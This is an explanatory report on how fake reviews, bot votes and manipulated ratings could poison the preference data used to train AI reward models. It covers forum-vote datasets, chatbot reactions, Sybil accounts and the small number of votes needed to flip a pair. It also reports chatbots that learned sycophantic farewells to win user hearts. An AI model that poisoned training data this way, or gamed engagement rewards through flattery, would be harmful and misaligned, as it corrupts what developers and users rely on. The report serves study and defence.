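# Synthetic Ratings and Reviews as a Threat to Preference Data Used in AI Training

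## What preference data is and how a rating can be synthetic

Preference data records which of two or more items people judged better. AI developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why the data works so well.

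The judgments come from paid annotators who compare answers, chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button or pick one of two replies, members of public forums who vote on each other's posts, and customers who leave stars and written reviews. Software can now produce any of these signals, and so can people paid to lie. Contamination means that preference data includes records that do not express a real person's judgment, whether or not anyone meant harm. Poisoning is contamination that someone introduces deliberately to change what a model learns.

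### From a judgment to a trained model

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred. The mark is relative, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from the comparison even when both answers are wrong or both are right. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer (one early project at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-step scale), but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. A developer can just as easily turn ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, much as *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did with the vote totals of forum posts.

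To learn from such pairs, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%.

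The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For every pair in the data, training applies a penalty of −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, identifies this as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to differences in reward.

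Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The total penalty is

−70 ln sigmoid(d) − 30 ln sigmoid(−d)

and it is smallest where sigmoid(d) = 0.7, which means d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each vote for A raises the gap with a force of 1 − sigmoid(d), and each vote for B lowers it with a force of sigmoid(d). At 0.85 the two sides balance, since 70 × 0.3 and 30 × 0.7 both equal 21. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on a family of image generators, describes the general result: the reward model's win probabilities move until they line up with the win rates in the human data. Nothing in the sum depends on who cast a vote, so a false one weighs as much as an honest one.

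The 0.85 has meaning only as the difference between two scores. Adding five points to both would leave every probability unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, among other tests, and not by its raw scores. A single score per answer also can't represent every pattern of preference. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences, a limitation that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tries to remove. Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair. The reward model has to score answers that nobody compared, based on their similarity to answers that were compared, so a vote affects the scores of answers well beyond its own pair.

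The next step is to train the policy, the model that will actually talk to users. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake the policy could drift towards any odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a second penalty, which grows as the policy's output moves away from that of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a setting called τ fixes how much it counts. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

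new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

If the starting model in the two-answer example gives A and B equally often, then with τ = 1 the trained policy gives A 70% of the time, matching the vote. With τ = 0.1, it gives A about 99.98% of the time. A low τ therefore turns a 70–30 split of opinion into a policy that almost always gives A, whether the majority is real or manufactured.

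Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023 and pursues the same goal in one stage. The solution above derives the best policy from the scores, and DPO inverts it to express the scores in terms of the policy. An answer's score equals τ × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so developers can apply the Bradley–Terry penalty directly to the policy's probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classes this as an implicit reward. DPO saves work, but it leaves developers without a separate scorer to inspect for problems before the preferences reach the policy.

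### Machine-written and false are different properties

A synthetic review is a review that an AI system wrote entirely or mostly. A synthetic rating is a star, vote or click that software produced in place of a person's own judgment. A fake review misrepresents the reviewer's experience or independence, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. People often confuse these with one another and with AI feedback, which developers use openly.

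Suppose a customer buys a kettle, likes it, gives it four stars and asks a chatbot to tidy up her review. Her preference is real even though the text is synthetic. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* mentions non-native English speakers who use AI this way to get their wording right. Amazon and Trustpilot said they would accept such reviews if they reflect a genuine experience, while Yelp requires reviewers to write their own copy. Her four stars mean the same thing under either policy, but the text is slightly less reliable. If the chatbot changes "fine" to "superb", a dataset built from the text will overstate how much she liked the kettle.

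Now suppose the kettle's seller asks the same chatbot for twenty reviews by customers who do not exist. These reviews reflect no one's preference. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), a business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. None of these tests depends on whether a machine wrote the text. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority's guidance, *Fake consumer reviews*, likewise defines a fake review by whether it reflects a person's genuine experience.

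The FTC has had more difficulty with the tools that generate reviews. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency claimed that the feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use". Two commissioners dissented, and a consent order barred Rytr from offering the service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside. It reasoned that the mere possibility of misuse does not make a technology unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The original claim does seem too strong for review generators in general, because a product's buyer and its seller could both use one, and the finished text may not show which of them did.

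A person can also fabricate reviews by hand. The FTC gives the example of a business that employs someone to write fifty reviews of a product under different names. A perfect detector of machine writing would pass all fifty, even though none reports a real preference. A paid review is not necessarily fabricated, because someone who accepts money for an honest review still reports a real preference. The FTC's rule does not prohibit such reviews.

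A customer may use a kettle, dislike it, and still give it five stars in exchange for a gift card. Which?, the British consumer organization, calls such reviews "misleading" and reserves "fake" for reviews not based on first-hand experience. FTC staff guidance makes a similar distinction. The section on fake reviews covers misstated experiences but not misstated opinions. A separate section prohibits businesses from buying reviews that express a particular sentiment, but the customer who accepts the gift card violates neither section. For preference training, a misstated opinion usually matters more than a misstated experience because the opinion becomes the label. A review can therefore pass the legal test for a genuine experience and still add a false preference to the data.

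An automated vote contains no text. A script awards five stars, upvotes a post or picks answer A, and the vote reflects only the result its operator wants. The FTC rule treats a star rating without words as a review, and it separately bans the commercial trade in bot-made followers, likes and similar signs of influence. A vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer doesn't fit neatly into either definition. Such a vote needs less conversion than any other kind of false feedback because it already has the form of a preference pair.

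In AI feedback, a developer asks a language model which of two answers is better and trains on its choice. Zhong and colleagues trace the practice to work by Bai and colleagues, who combined a model's labels for harmlessness with human labels for helpfulness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, used an off-the-shelf model in place of human annotators for tasks such as summarizing text, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. No person makes the individual judgments, but nobody claims otherwise, and the developer can compare the labels with human ones and correct for known faults. The publisher Manning's outline of a book chapter on the subject describes a trade-off between noise and bias. People are inconsistent but lean less in any one direction, while an AI judge is consistent but may repeat the same errors. Many pipelines use both, sending the hard or sensitive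 cases to people, though Lambert notes that the proportions behind the latest models are unknown.

AI feedback of this kind is a design choice, and calling it contamination would make the term less precise. The same rating would contaminate a dataset if an annotator hired to give his own opinion had copied it from a chatbot without disclosing it.

The best reason to worry more about false judgments than AI-written text is that both answers in an ordinary preference pair usually come from an AI model. The method still works because the label records what somebody thought of the text. A filter that removed every AI-written review would discard the real opinion of a satisfied kettle buyer who used AI to write it, but keep false reviews that one man wrote himself and posted under fifty names.

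AI-written reviews can still do harm when the votes on them are genuine. Lambert lists a preference for length and for certain formatting among the biases that pass from preference data into models. If readers sincerely mark long, polished AI reviews as more helpful, a reward model trained on their votes can learn to favor length and polish. Removing fake accounts would not remove these votes, because real readers cast them. This problem is older than synthetic ratings, and human writers can cause it too.

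### The path from platform to policy

A false rating passes through four stages before it affects what a chatbot tells its users. It begins on a platform, among honest votes, where the operator can still see the account, the timing and perhaps a purchase. Someone then gathers the ratings into a dataset. Wang and colleagues define a training example as a prompt, two answers and a label, with no field for the person who cast the vote, so much of the evidence of fraud can disappear at this stage. When a reward model is trained on the dataset, the false label slightly shifts its scores, including those for answers the false rater never saw. Finally, the policy learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the dataset.

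As *From Approximation to Emergence* observes, a newly trained policy can in turn change which comparisons people make next, because they go on to judge the answers it writes.

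## Which public ratings and reviews are used to train AI models

Like AI feedback, public feedback saves developers the cost of paid annotators, because forum members, reviewers and chatbot users give their judgments for free. Developers and academics have published methods for training on forum votes, user-written text, citations, and users' reactions in chat products. They also train on votes between two AI answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists Chatbot Arena, a collection of these votes, among the large human preference datasets.

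### Forum votes

The use of forum votes at scale goes back to Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). The paper added a stage called preference model pretraining, in which the reward model trains on millions of pairs from public websites before it trains on a small set of purpose-made comparisons. This was meant to get more out of the small sets, which typically had thousands or tens of thousands of pairs.

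Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million of the pairs. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added one point if the asker had accepted it. Two answers to the same question formed a pair if their scores differed.

Because of the logarithm, a vote counts most when an answer has few of them. An answer's first upvote raises its score from 0 to 1, while an answer with 100 upvotes scores 7 and needs another 81 to reach 8. Acceptance by the asker also adds one point, so someone who controlled the account that asked the question could match those 81 votes with one click.

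Askell and colleagues collected 1.1 million pairs from Reddit. Each pair consisted of two comment threads that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, where the version of a passage that an editor had restored after suspected vandalism counted as better. For the Reddit data, they used only forums on a list they trusted and removed comments written by bots. These steps did not screen voters, so they would miss a bot that voted but never commented.

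The extra stage reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons that larger models needed. It worked better when Askell and colleagues taught the model to label answers as good or bad instead of ranking them. The advantage was about 5 percentage points of accuracy with 500 purpose-made pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They attribute this to the model often having to unlearn a detailed forum ranking when the final data ranks things differently. If so, later training may also weaken the effect of false forum votes, but they did not test this by planting any.

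For WorldPM, a project from Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang and colleagues scored each answer by its upvotes minus its downvotes, counted the asker's acceptance as one more upvote, and paired answers with different scores. They first trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit. The Stack Exchange version did best on all five of their benchmarks. On one of them, RMB, it picked the better answer 76.7% of the time, against 66.1% for Quora and 59.5% for Reddit. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stack Exchange's stricter quality control makes its votes more reliable. Pairs from its mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole network, so votes on mathematics can affect how a model judges answers on unrelated subjects, and false votes presumably could too.

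They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained models of up to 72 billion parameters. To test the benefit, they trained two reward models on in-house preference data, after first training one of them on the forum votes. They then used each reward model to train a policy. The paper's summary reports gains of 4% to 8% on in-house tests, but only the three largest of the five results fall in that range. The improvements ranged from 1.1 points on open-ended questions to 7.9 on coding.

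Very few votes can decide a pair in this system. Most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply and many replies have no upvotes, so they yield no pair. One vote on either of two unvoted answers creates a pair, and two votes can reverse a pair that honest voters had separated by one. Wang and colleagues found that training on pairs one or two votes apart worked about as well as training on pairs with wider gaps on most benchmarks, but scored lower on RewardBench (79.9%, against 84% to 86% for the wider gaps). A developer therefore has little reason to discard the close pairs. In training, a pair won by one vote also carries the same label as a pair won by a hundred, so the labels that take the fewest votes to falsify count as much as any other.

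Wang and colleagues tried to remove noise from the forum pairs by dropping every pair that an existing reward model ranked differently from the voters. This raised the RewardBench score of the model trained on Quora data from 69.0% to 85.4%, but made little difference for Stack Exchange. When they trained a model on only the discarded Stack Exchange pairs, it scored the wrong answer higher about as reliably as the other models scored the right one higher. They concluded that the filter only keeps pairs that match the existing model's rankings, and that developers should treat contradictory votes as genuine human preferences rather than assume they are noise.

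The experiment does not support the second half of that conclusion. Training on pairs selected because they contradict a reward model will produce the opposite of that model's preferences, whether the voters were sincere, careless or paid. The result is what one would expect if every discarded label were false. Wang and colleagues may still be right about Stack Exchange, but they would need evidence about the voters to show it.

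In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) also used forum votes to train a writing assistant for people who reply to strangers in distress. They collected over 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. They first trained a small open model to imitate highly voted replies, then trained it with DPO on 4,390 preference pairs. Some of these paired a reply from the top 2% by score with one from the bottom 15%, with scores at least 15 points apart. In the rest, a top human reply was preferred to the model's own. A last round of training used 675 pairs derived from the ratings of paid crowdworkers.

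After DPO training on Reddit votes, crowdworkers rated the model's replies 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.93 for the original Reddit comments, and also rated them safer. The 15-point gap makes each label harder to fake than in WorldPM. But Kim and colleagues' specialized Reddit-based preference set is so much smaller that a manipulator would need only 44 false pairs to make up 1% of it, compared with 150,000 for WorldPM.

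### Reviews and other text that users write

Someone who writes a book review has a preference even if no one votes on the review. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, a project with co-authors at Amazon, found a way to train on it. Their method, PUGC, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a piece of user-written text and writes a question that the text could answer.
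2. The same model checks that the text really contains enough information to answer it, and drops the question if not.
3. The policy writes several answers to the question.
4. A reward model scores each answer with the original text beside it as a reference.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair.

The human text serves as the answer key but never appears in the pair itself. Suppose a seller posts a fabricated review saying that a kettle is silent. The method might turn this into the question "Is this kettle noisy?" and give the best score to an answer that says no. The pair would then contain two AI-written answers and a label based on the seller's claim, with no reference to the review.

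In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues used 60,000 texts from Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The texts came from general web pages, Stack Exchange and similar sources. After an adjustment for answer length, the trained model won 35.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The same model trained on pairs from a standard set of prompts won 26.6%. A separate test used reviews from Goodreads, a site where readers review books. When GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to book questions, the model trained on Goodreads reviews had a 7% higher win rate against the version trained on general text.

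Tan and colleagues call the method robust to text quality because adding more text helped far more than choosing better examples. However, they measured quality with a score from another language model, which could rate a well-written review highly even if the reviewer had never opened the book. The finding suggests that the method tolerates clumsy writing, but it doesn't show whether the method tolerates dishonest reviews.

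### Citations

Citations are also a kind of public endorsement, though they accumulate slowly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on 2.1 million papers from the preprint site arXiv to create 720,341 pairs matched by field and period, and treated the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to predict the preferred paper from titles, abstracts and dates. Its 30-billion-parameter version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published in the year after its training data ended.

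The judge then became a reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, the second model writes a group of ideas and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of seven others earns 5/7. Even when every citation is honest, citations measure preference only indirectly, because researchers cite papers that are fashionable or widely cited as well as papers they find useful. Tong and colleagues print one example in which the judge's reasoning includes "citation momentum". A model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to propose ideas that attract attention, whether or not they show good taste.

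### Reactions inside chat products

The most direct documented way for public feedback to reach a working chatbot is through the chatbot itself. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these "love" reactions.

Han and colleagues labeled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, because the user sees only one answer and a heart therefore doesn't produce a preference pair. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The reward model outputs the probability that an answer will receive a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later.

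Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from the reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained the policy on this model, together with separate reward models for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them. A weight of 0.3 raised the increase to 28%, but the chatbot also began saying goodbye when there was no reason to, sometimes in every message of a conversation. The policy had learned to do this because users often leave a heart when they sign off. The chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% at the lower weight.

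The reward model also penalized correct refusals, since people rarely like being refused. Filtering out these examples with a safety classifier helped only slightly. Han and colleagues, who describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", decided against major filtering and relied on the safety reward to compensate. That may work for dangerous requests, but the safety reward would not offset a thousand coordinated hearts on harmless answers that praise a particular kettle. The training set held about 100,000 messages with hearts, so a thousand false ones would be about 1% of the positive examples if all were included.

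A second Meta team came to a more cautious view. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators who compared replies provided the main reward. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue chatting within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. In a small study, the models for continued chatting and thumbs-up broadly agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. They still proved unsuitable for direct optimization, because the policy could exploit several biases:

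- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, so the reward model favors long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and farewells are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy problem that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can raise its accuracy by recognizing the activity without judging the reply.
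- The model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

Honest users produce all four of these biases.

The team's doubts grew with Version 12, which the reward model scored above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user traffic but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. When it went live, users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the policy having moved beyond the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. They then used the signals for continued chatting and thumbs-up only as extra scores in rejection sampling, where they generate several replies and train the next version to imitate the best one. Public reactions therefore still influence what the model learns, but only indirectly, by helping to select the replies it imitates.

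The two Meta papers conflict less than they seem to. Han and colleagues got a useful gain from giving hearts a small weight, but a larger weight caused noticeable problems. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' decision to use such signals only as a supplement.

### Product star ratings

Star ratings of products and hotels are the most familiar public ratings, but there is no documented case of a developer using them to train a general-purpose reward model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, since developers publish little about their data. The practice is probably rare, though, because a star rating judges a product rather than the quality of a written answer. The "helpful" votes that readers give to reviews would be easier to use for training reward models, because they can be used to compare pieces of text.

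Reviews more plausibly reach AI systems by other routes. Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where reviews are plentiful. At that stage, "five stars" is just a phrase that tends to appear near certain other words. Many chatbots can also search the web, and one that looks up a kettle may read and summarize its reviews. A fake review can mislead a customer this way the day after it is posted, without affecting any model's training.

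Recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, use ratings most directly. Han and colleagues trace their own method to this field, whose systems have long learned from clicks, views and likes. A recommender can use star ratings as training labels as they are, so false ratings can seriously damage a shop's own software while barely affecting the reward model of a general chatbot.

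### How exposed each signal is

The table below compares the signals by what an outsider must do to fake each one and how widely developers are known to use it. The last column is a judgment based on how the methods work, not a measurement of how much contamination is present.

| Signal | What a manipulator must do | Largest documented use | Exposure of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Open accounts and vote | About 15 million pairs, at Alibaba | High |
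| In-product reactions | Use the chatbot and tap | One million labeled messages, at Meta | Moderate to high |
| User-written text | Post text that passes for real | 60,000 texts, in research | Moderate |
| Citations | Publish papers that cite the target | 720,341 pairs, in research | Low |
| Product stars | Post ratings | None for a general-purpose reward model | Low |

Forum votes rank highest because they combine open access, narrow margins and the largest scale. In both the Anthropic and the Alibaba work, training on more carefully chosen comparisons followed the forum stage, which limits the damage. The damage is also limited because, as Wang and colleagues point out, developers now check mathematics and code largely with fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward models are still needed where quality is a matter of taste, and false votes are hardest to spot there.

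In-product reactions affect the final model more directly, and a manipulator can choose the subject because the person who reacts also writes the prompt. But the company that runs the product can see the accounts involved, which a team that downloads forum totals usually cannot. The influence of a reaction also depends on how much weight the company gives it. Hearts, with a weight of 0.3, had far more influence over Meta's policy model than thumbs-ups that only helped rank candidate replies.

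An attacker needs no votes to exploit user-written text, because one convincing post can supply the reference for a preference pair. User-written text would be rated higher here if there were evidence that a major developer builds pairs this way in production. Citations are the hardest to fake because each one requires a paper, though software that writes papers would make this easier.

The risk of contamination in each dataset depends partly on its age. Anthropic collected its forum pairs in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots of that kind could not have written the answers, although people could still have rigged the votes. A developer that keeps using data this old avoids newer contamination but trains on older opinions.

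### What developers disclose

Published papers vary in how much they disclose about their data and methods. Askell and colleagues described almost all of their method in 2021, including the scoring formula and the names of the Reddit forums. Wang and colleagues are just as open about their Stack Exchange data, but they describe the comparisons used in the later stage only as "in-house preference data". Meta's teams name the reactions they tried and explain what went wrong. Han and colleagues give the exact weight of each reward but redacted the numbers from their chart of predicted against actual hearts.

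These papers describe particular experiments and products, so they do not establish what data was used to train the leading models on sale today. Tan and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose developer had not disclosed how it used human feedback. *RewardBench* (2024) called the technologies used for alignment "opaque", and in March 2026 Nie and colleagues still found the development of conversational AI "largely opaque".

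Public documents rarely show which signals trained a frontier model's reward model, in what proportions, from which years, or whether anyone checked the accounts that produced them.

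## How rating systems are manipulated and what it costs

Forum votes, reactions to chatbot responses and product star ratings all come from accounts, and on many sites anyone can open an account for free. Faking a rating takes little skill, so whether people do it depends mostly on what they earn from it and what it costs them. Economists and computer scientists studied that question for about two decades before ChatGPT, mainly in hotels, shops and film recommendations.

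### Why one account is not one person

A vote total is informative because it adds up separate opinions. If one person controls fifty accounts, a total of fifty votes may reflect only one opinion. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts, after a term Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, where a computer might store copies of a file on several unfamiliar machines so that the file survives if one of them loses its copy. This precaution fails if all the copies are on a single machine that uses several identities.

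Douceur considered a network with no central authority to vouch for its members. Two members can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a single machine needs for one. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with a thousand times that member's resources can pass as a thousand members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under new names without limit. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much either, because if three vouchers are enough, three colluding members can admit as many fake members as they like.

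A website can guard against fake accounts better than such a network because its operator can decide who gets an account. But many operators check only an email address or phone number, which leaves the decision to whoever issues those. Douceur warned that systems relying on such indirect certification can lose their protection when the issuer changes its practices for unrelated reasons. His proof doesn't rule out trustworthy online votes, but it implies that a vote total is only as trustworthy as the scarcest thing a person needs to open an account. Requiring only an email address, which is easy to get, therefore gives little reason to trust the total.

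Someone can escape a bad reputation by opening accounts one after another. Friedman and Resnick (1999) modeled this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* as a repeated game in which members meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. If names are permanent, members can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheat can take the 2 points, pick a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

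In principle, the members could deter cheats by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offense, but then one vandal or one slip of the finger would destroy the whole community. Friedman and Resnick proved that once the game includes a small rate of error, no stable arrangement does much better than making newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record. This penalizes honest newcomers. In one case they describe, a member who said she was 15 deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies. The group began checking that new members really were such parents, and the suspicion discouraged some of them.

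A forum could give less weight to votes from new accounts. This would hinder anyone relying on throwaway accounts, but it would also reduce the influence of honest newcomers, and a patient manipulator could wait until the accounts were old enough for their votes to count fully. Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. An entry fee makes each extra name expensive but also keeps out people who would gain little from joining. A certificate could instead give each person one pseudonym per community for life without revealing who they are, but a central authority, which Douceur's network lacked, would have to check that nobody receives two.

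### What invented users do to a recommender

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured how far invented users could shift a recommender system. They used a stored copy of data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group, so no real customer saw the results. The data held 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 invented users, who gave 22 target films either the highest or the lowest mark and all other films an unremarkable one.

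One of the two algorithms they tested predicts how much a person will like a film from the ratings of up to 20 similar users, called neighbors:

predicted rating = the person's own average + weighted average of (neighbor's rating of the film − neighbor's own average)

Neighbors with more similar tastes get larger weights. An invented user with conventional tastes resembles many real people, so it can become a neighbor to many of them at once. If few real users have rated the film, the invented ones have little competition for the 20 neighbor places.

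In the strongest attack, 100 invented users rated the other films close to their public averages. Predictions for the target films rose by 1.3 points on the five-point scale. Before the attack, a user's top 40 recommendations contained 0.57 of the 22 target films on average, and the attack raised that figure about nineteenfold. Even 25 invented users raised the predictions by about one point. The other algorithm, which looks for similar films instead of similar users, was much more resistant, with no prediction shift above half a point. One attack meant to make it recommend the target films less often made it recommend them over three times as often.

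The hundred invented users made up only 1.3% of all users, but each rated every film, so together they supplied 340,400 ratings, about a quarter of the new total. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a few extremely active accounts than about 1% contamination. Its numbers also don't carry over to reward models, which learn one scoring rule for everybody and have no neighbors for an attacker to imitate. A more general lesson is that attacks may barely affect overall accuracy. None of these attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only that measure could easily have missed them.

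### How one early vote attracts others

False votes can also change how honest people vote. This effect is hard to see in ordinary data, because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) avoided this problem by randomly giving comments on a news-aggregation site a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News.

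The false upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The false downvote had no lasting effect on average. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, Taylor (2013) explains that some readers followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions canceled out. He and his co-authors found little evidence that the false votes had merely attracted a more positive set of voters, and at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

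Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit and found a different pattern. They assigned votes at random to 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, then checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, an upvote did not reliably raise the final score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%.

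Readers of the first site corrected unfair downvotes on comments, while Reddit's readers added to them. The difference may come from how the sites order comments. Reddit ranks them by score and by default shows only the top 200, so a comment that starts with a downvote may not be seen by readers who would have upvoted it. The first site ordered comments by time. Neither experiment tested this explanation. A few very large scores also dominate the Reddit averages, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact percentages.

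Glenski and Weninger's software cast about 129,000 votes on Reddit in five months, and they checked periodically that the site had not blocked it or ignored its votes. The votes were scattered at random, which made them harder to notice than a campaign for one seller would be, but they show that a large live platform once accepted automated voting on this scale.

This kind of herding is a problem for anyone who trains on forum votes, because deleting a false vote doesn't remove the votes it attracted, which come from real people with real accounts. One of those votes can decide which answer is preferred in a WorldPM pair. Anthropic's logarithmic formula is less sensitive. If an answer with plenty of votes gains another 25%, its unrounded score rises by log₂ 1.25, or about 0.32, which changes the rounded score about a third of the time. Neither voting experiment included Stack Exchange, the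 main source of pairs for both projects, and its readers may follow each other less.

### Who fakes reviews

Researchers can't reliably count fake reviews by reading them, because the people who write them try to sound like customers. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) instead compared reviews of the same 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months.

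Mayzlin and colleagues looked at whether the ratings gap between the sites varied with a hotel's incentive to cheat. A direct comparison of ratings would have been misleading, because TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher overall, with an average of 3.52 stars against 3.95 on the other site. The owner of a single independent hotel keeps the profit from a fake review. A company with forty hotels gains at only one of them, but all forty may suffer if someone exposes the fraud. An Irish group was hurt in this way after an executive at one of its hotels solicited positive reviews. TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in the group.

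The reviews were consistent with these incentives. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site, 37 of them with five stars. They also estimated that a hotel next door to an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbor.

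These estimates are differences between types of hotel, so they miss any cheating that all types do equally. They also assume that users of the two sites like independent hotels equally. If TripAdvisor attracted people who love small hotels, the extra positive reviews could be honest. The extra negative reviews of neighboring hotels are harder to explain innocently.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used Yelp's filter as a stand-in for fraud. The filter had caught roughly 16% of restaurant reviews, but that figure is not a fraud rate, since a filter can catch honest reviews and miss fake ones. According to the summary in *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), filtered reviews were more common for independent restaurants, restaurants with low ratings and those with more close competitors.

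Sherry He and colleagues had more direct evidence, because they watched sellers recruit reviewers. Their research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for people to buy a product, post a five-star review and receive a full refund. Between October 2019 and June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products this way. When the team tracked the groups in 2020, it found about 23 on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and more than 500 new requests a day, though many people probably belonged to several groups.

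After recruitment began, the products received about twice as many reviews per week, and the average new rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at its peak. The rating gain disappeared within two to four weeks. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. A developer who copied the reviews in the meantime would have kept the ones Amazon later removed.

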